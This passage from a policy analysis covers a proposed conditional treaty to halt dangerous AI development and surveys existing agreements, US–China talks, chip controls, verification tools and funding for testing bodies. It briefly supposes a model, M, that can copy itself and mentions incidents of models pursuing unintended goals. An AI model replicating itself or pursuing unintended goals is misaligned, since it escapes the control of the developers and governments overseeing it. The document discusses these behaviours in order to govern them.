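A treaty can't by itself impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. MIRI justifies using force against non-members by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and states and lawyers dispute how early a country may act before one occurs. A training run that might eventually lead to superintelligence would be hard to fit within even a broad reading of the article.

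The Security Council could provide a firmer legal basis by binding all UN members. It did this in 2004, when it required every state to pass laws against helping terrorists acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on large training runs, but they would have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto it.

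## What governments have agreed so far and what is recommended next

As of early December 2026, no international agreement required any state to halt AI development, even if testers found a dangerous model. Governments had agreed on principles, scientific reports and ways to stay in contact. A conditional treaty could build on several of these agreements, but it would have to define what triggers a halt and require states to carry it out.

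### Agreements among many states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that month, but China did not. Parties to the treaty must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty does not require them to impose either.

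The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, so it probably would not have covered M, the model in the earlier example, which was still in training.

The declarations from the international AI summits deal with frontier models more directly, but they aren't legally binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain didn't sign it.

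Companies went further than governments at Seoul. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that both American and Chinese developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. These commitments contain both a trigger and a duty to stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A company can also retreat from its own pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

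The Trump administration's voluntary accord with six American companies is less demanding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor its models' safety, and announce how it will prevent its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January 2027. The auditors might gather evidence useful for a treaty, but none of the milestones requires a company to stop work on a model that its auditor finds dangerous.

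The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but they don't prescribe policy. Governments can discuss the summary at the dialogue. Neither body deals with military AI. A yearly report would come too late to stop a model like M, but the panel could help governments agree in advance on which test results should count as evidence of danger.

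### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement rules out one use of AI but does not limit how capable AI may become.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their governments later agreed to hold regular talks, and that the first took place in September.

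The White House published the results of the next summit on 25 September. The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for contacting each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

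An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be an obvious reason to use the channel, especially if it hit computers in the other country. The discovery that M could copy itself might not be, because M had done no harm outside the laboratory. A conditional treaty depends on sharing such results, since testers may find a danger before it causes damage. The two governments could extend the channel to cover serious test results and set a deadline for reporting them before they agree on how to respond.

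On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

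Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems.

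Bessent's description covers more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is vaguer. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. The person who gave the order would then only be approving what the AI had chosen. Even a precise rule would restrict only how armies use AI, so both countries could keep developing more capable systems.

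Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The table compares these agreements with the 2025 version of the conditional treaty.

| Agreement | Trigger | Duty to stop | Verification | Enforcement |
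|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed conditional treaty | AISIs find an unacceptable risk | States halt the model | Audits, cloud reports, chip monitoring and inspections | National law, with no agreed response to a state that refuses |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None | None, but parties must consider bans on some uses | National oversight and reports to the other parties | National remedies, and talks between states |
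| Summit declarations (2023–2025) | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Each company's own thresholds | A voluntary promise | Mostly the company's own publications | None |
| US accord with six companies (2026) | None | None | External auditors and board committees | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | None | None | None, only scientific reports | None |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | None | None, but people decide on nuclear use | None | None |
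| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Undefined incidents lead to contact | None | Exchange of information | None |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | None | None, but people take part in military decisions | None announced | None |

Only AI companies have promised to stop developing a model under stated conditions. The two states that matter most to a pause have agreed to talk and to warn each other. Those agreements would be useful under a treaty, but they require very little of either state without one.

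### The Trump administration's position

Within a day, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also thought the technology needed careful watching.

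He sounded more open to rules after the summit. Announcing the guardrails, he said that super intelligence "may be too super". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

These remarks are compatible if Trump objects mainly to global bodies and to expensive rules. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would avoid the first objection, but the second would be harder to avoid because halting the best American model could plausibly wipe out a lot of market value. A conditional treaty would postpone that loss until the trigger was met, although investors might value AI companies less as soon as the United States signed.

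Bessent has been the administration's main negotiator with China on AI. In September, he focused on setting up the incident channel. In November, he said the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd reports that he blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". He said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with this competition.

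This is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, because its defences would stop improving while foreign models got better at attacking them. It is weaker against a mutual pause, because although attackers could still use the models that existed when the pause began, defenders would also keep the American models that Bessent considers superior. But the United States would have to be confident that China had stopped, and it doesn't yet have the tools to check.

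### Beijing's position

Chinese officials have objected more to American controls on technology than to slowing development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on access to foreign data centres. When a reporter asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, the Los Angeles Times reports.

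In Shenzhen, Xi asked China and the United States to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The conditional treaty has the same purpose, but Xi did not propose a trigger or a duty to halt development.

Beijing has a practical reason to distrust a slowdown that comes with chip controls. If China stopped training while the United States kept most of the world's AI chips, China would give up progress and still have fewer chips when the pause ended. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington wanted China's help while restricting Chinese access to compute.

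In November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So the talks can continue despite new export controls, at least while neither side has to give up anything valuable.

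China's domestic rules might make a pause easier to carry out there. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system in which developers must register and test their models, and regulators keep updating the technical standards. Regulators built the system largely to control information online, and it isn't designed to detect loss of control. But it already lets them collect evidence about models and give orders to developers, while the American accord depends on companies' cooperation.

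### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, so someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today could still sign.

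The Institute for Progress examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace it would help. It found some evidence for the first claim. In one study of an open AI safety problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates in a simple forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

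It is less clear how much this has sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. The institute thinks the letter's other two claims rest mostly on qualitative arguments. It still considers the possible harm serious enough to justify preparing now.

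The heads of several laboratories also support managing the pace of AI. The institute names Altman, Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind. That doesn't mean they agree on a treaty. Amodei rejects a halt and wants a speed limit, while Altman and Brockman have proposed that developers demonstrate safeguards before crossing agreed thresholds. Their companies could support research on verification for years without having to slow down.

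The Institute for Progress tries to make "pacing" more precise by putting it in if-then form. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. Even so, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

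This resembles the conditional treaty but could lead to a different decision about M. The treaty would stop M because testers had found it dangerous. The institute's rule would apply to research activities, so the company might be able to finish M as long as M was not automating research beyond the threshold. An incentive is also weaker than an order, because a company that expected to win the race might turn down the incentive.

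The institute gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method. Another is a series of incidents in which models pursue unintended goals, causing a certain amount of total harm within a given period.

Governments would have to define such thresholds carefully. CNA reports that at the meeting on 3 December, White House officials and the companies repeated the government's view that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A treaty that used encryption as a trigger would need to specify which systems an attack had to break, with what resources and how quickly. Otherwise the government with the most to lose from a pause could decide that the threat was not yet immediate.

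### Whether China would gain

Trump has long argued that regulating AI would hold back American companies and help China take the lead, according to KJZZ. How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends partly on how large that lead is. The Institute for Progress puts it at about eight months. If China kept up its pace, American companies could observe two of the 90-day waits Amodei has proposed and still be about two months ahead. The Los Angeles Times notes that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. If those measures are right, even one wait might put China ahead.

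The institute would first extend the US lead over China. It estimates that American and allied companies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that China has access to about a tenth as much as the United States. China closes part of the gap by buying chips under license, smuggling them, renting them, and possibly ordering them through companies in other countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its best model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

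Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage in compute to well over 100 times, which the institute expects to add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add about seven more, by an industry estimate. The institute thinks the total lead could exceed two years in the best case. For that to happen, the chip controls would have to add more than nine months, because the current eight-month lead and the additional seven months total only 15.

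A longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work, and the institute argues it would also strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. But Beijing objects most to the controls that create the lead, and in Gan's model a follower that expects to do badly in a race has more to gain from cheating on an agreement. The institute's plan could therefore make a slowdown safer for the United States but harder to negotiate with China.

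The 2025 treaty would give sceptics another reason to worry because American companies are ahead, so the first model to meet the trigger would probably be American. Chinese companies could then legally keep working until their own models failed the same test. The United States would lose most of its lead but should not fall far behind, provided China's testers were as strict as its own. To protect itself, the United States could insist on a joint test for every model that approaches the same capability, and on a right to resume work if China refused a joint test.

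According to Sheehan, China introduced the world's most detailed AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. This is some evidence that regulating AI doesn't always benefit a country's rivals, and it suggests that the United States could require registration, testing and incident reports without losing the AI race. It isn't evidence that the United States could halt AI development without losing, because a halt would be a far greater burden.

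### What to do before a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues recommended measures that governments could introduce without waiting for a treaty, including audits, incident reports, cloud reporting and research on verification.

The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and information about how companies manage the risks of automated research. The US government privately collected this kind of information about frontier models in January 2024, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never completed it. A new law would be harder for the next administration to drop.

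The government can use such reports only if it has people who can judge them. The institute recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AISI. That would buy 2,800 H100s at $30,000 each, slightly fewer than are needed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The sum is modest, given that CAISI would have to judge the country's most advanced models under the conditional treaty.

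The institute also recommends that CAISI lead a consortium with industry to build verification tools. The consortium would set up hardware for testing, organise prize competitions and build a data centre designed for inspection. The precedent for the competitions is ZPrize, which paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs and produced average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, with gains of up to 150 times in one category. With an average gain of that size, proofs like FlashProve's would still take too much computation to run for every answer, but inspectors could check many more answers than they can now.

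The institute concedes that contestants in a prize competition will not attack a device as hard as a major intelligence agency would. It also accepts that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the tools less, but thinks speed matters more than their approval. That priority is reasonable for early prototypes, but a device cannot verify a treaty with China if Beijing refuses to install it. Chinese engineers should probably examine the designs before the United States spends heavily on producing them.

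A second, highly secure data centre would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. The institute cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a pilot and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. The institute would keep this centre separate from the one for inspectors, because verification equipment may give attackers or dishonest staff another way in. Secure storage would help during a pause, since an order to stop training M would achieve little if another state had stolen its weights.

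The institute proposes that the dialogue with China cover common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. It also proposes discussing which verification tools each country might accept, and whether the two would inspect each other or rely on a third party. The institute warns that each government will be tempted to claim it is managing the risk when it isn't, so the guidelines would be worth much more if compliance were checked.

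The institute wants national testing bodies to work on the same questions. Ten of them belong to an international network that includes the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. The institute now counts China among the countries with a similar body, so the network could cooperate with that body. They could start by testing a model whose weights anyone can download, since no government would have to reveal a secret. If their results differed, they could find out why before a pause depended on such tests.

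Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, expects less from diplomacy and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would share warnings about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, while researchers outside government discussed less sensitive subjects.

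His main concern about these exchanges is that a method for testing a capability can also help someone build it. He would accept some of this risk. He thinks that if a technique made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Officials could discuss their general approach if the technical details were too dangerous to share.

Sheehan doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other. But officials who have worked on a risk can usually tell whether their counterparts have too, and knowing this may keep each side from assuming the worst. This could prevent accidents caused by a country not knowing how to test its models. It would do much less when a country knows the danger but fears falling behind, which is the problem in Gan's model. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough and that governments might then have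 to adapt quickly.

The table sets out the main proposals. The costs without figures are the likely drawbacks.

| Step | Purpose | Cost | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Evidence about dangerous models | Companies' time and some confidential information | Legislatures, companies and auditors |
| Cloud reporting | Finding large training runs | Paperwork and some loss of privacy | Governments and cloud providers |
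| Larger budget for CAISI | Testers who can judge frontier models | At least $84 million a year | US Congress |
| Verification consortium | Inspection tools that work before a pause | Prizes, test hardware and a new data centre | CAISI, industry and donors |
| Secure data centre | Protecting dangerous weights | $37–50 million for a pilot | US defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres |
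| Guidelines in the US–China dialogue | Shared thresholds and acceptable inspections | Officials' time, and false assurances if nobody checks | Both governments |
| Cooperation among institutes | Test results that several states accept | Staff, and the risk of revealing test methods | The ten network members and China |
| AI safety in parallel | Safer models in both countries | Some help to a rival's capabilities | Both governments and independent researchers |
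| Tighter chip controls | A longer American lead | Lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation | US Congress and Commerce Department |

Most of these steps would be useful even if governments never signed a treaty, and the United States could take many of them alone. Chip controls are the most likely to interfere with the others. Sheehan wants to keep them out of the dialogue, and would leave it if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for chips. He argues that a government won't solve a difficult technical problem as a half-hearted concession. His argument is convincing for safety research, which depends on sustained effort, but less so for inspections, because a government can admit inspectors for purely selfish reasons without affecting what they find.

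Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their countries' trade truce was due to expire in January. They could use the meeting to decide which incidents and test results each country must report through the new channel, and how soon. Each country would then have to tell the other about a dangerous model while there might still be time to respond, but neither would have to slow down or admit inspectors.
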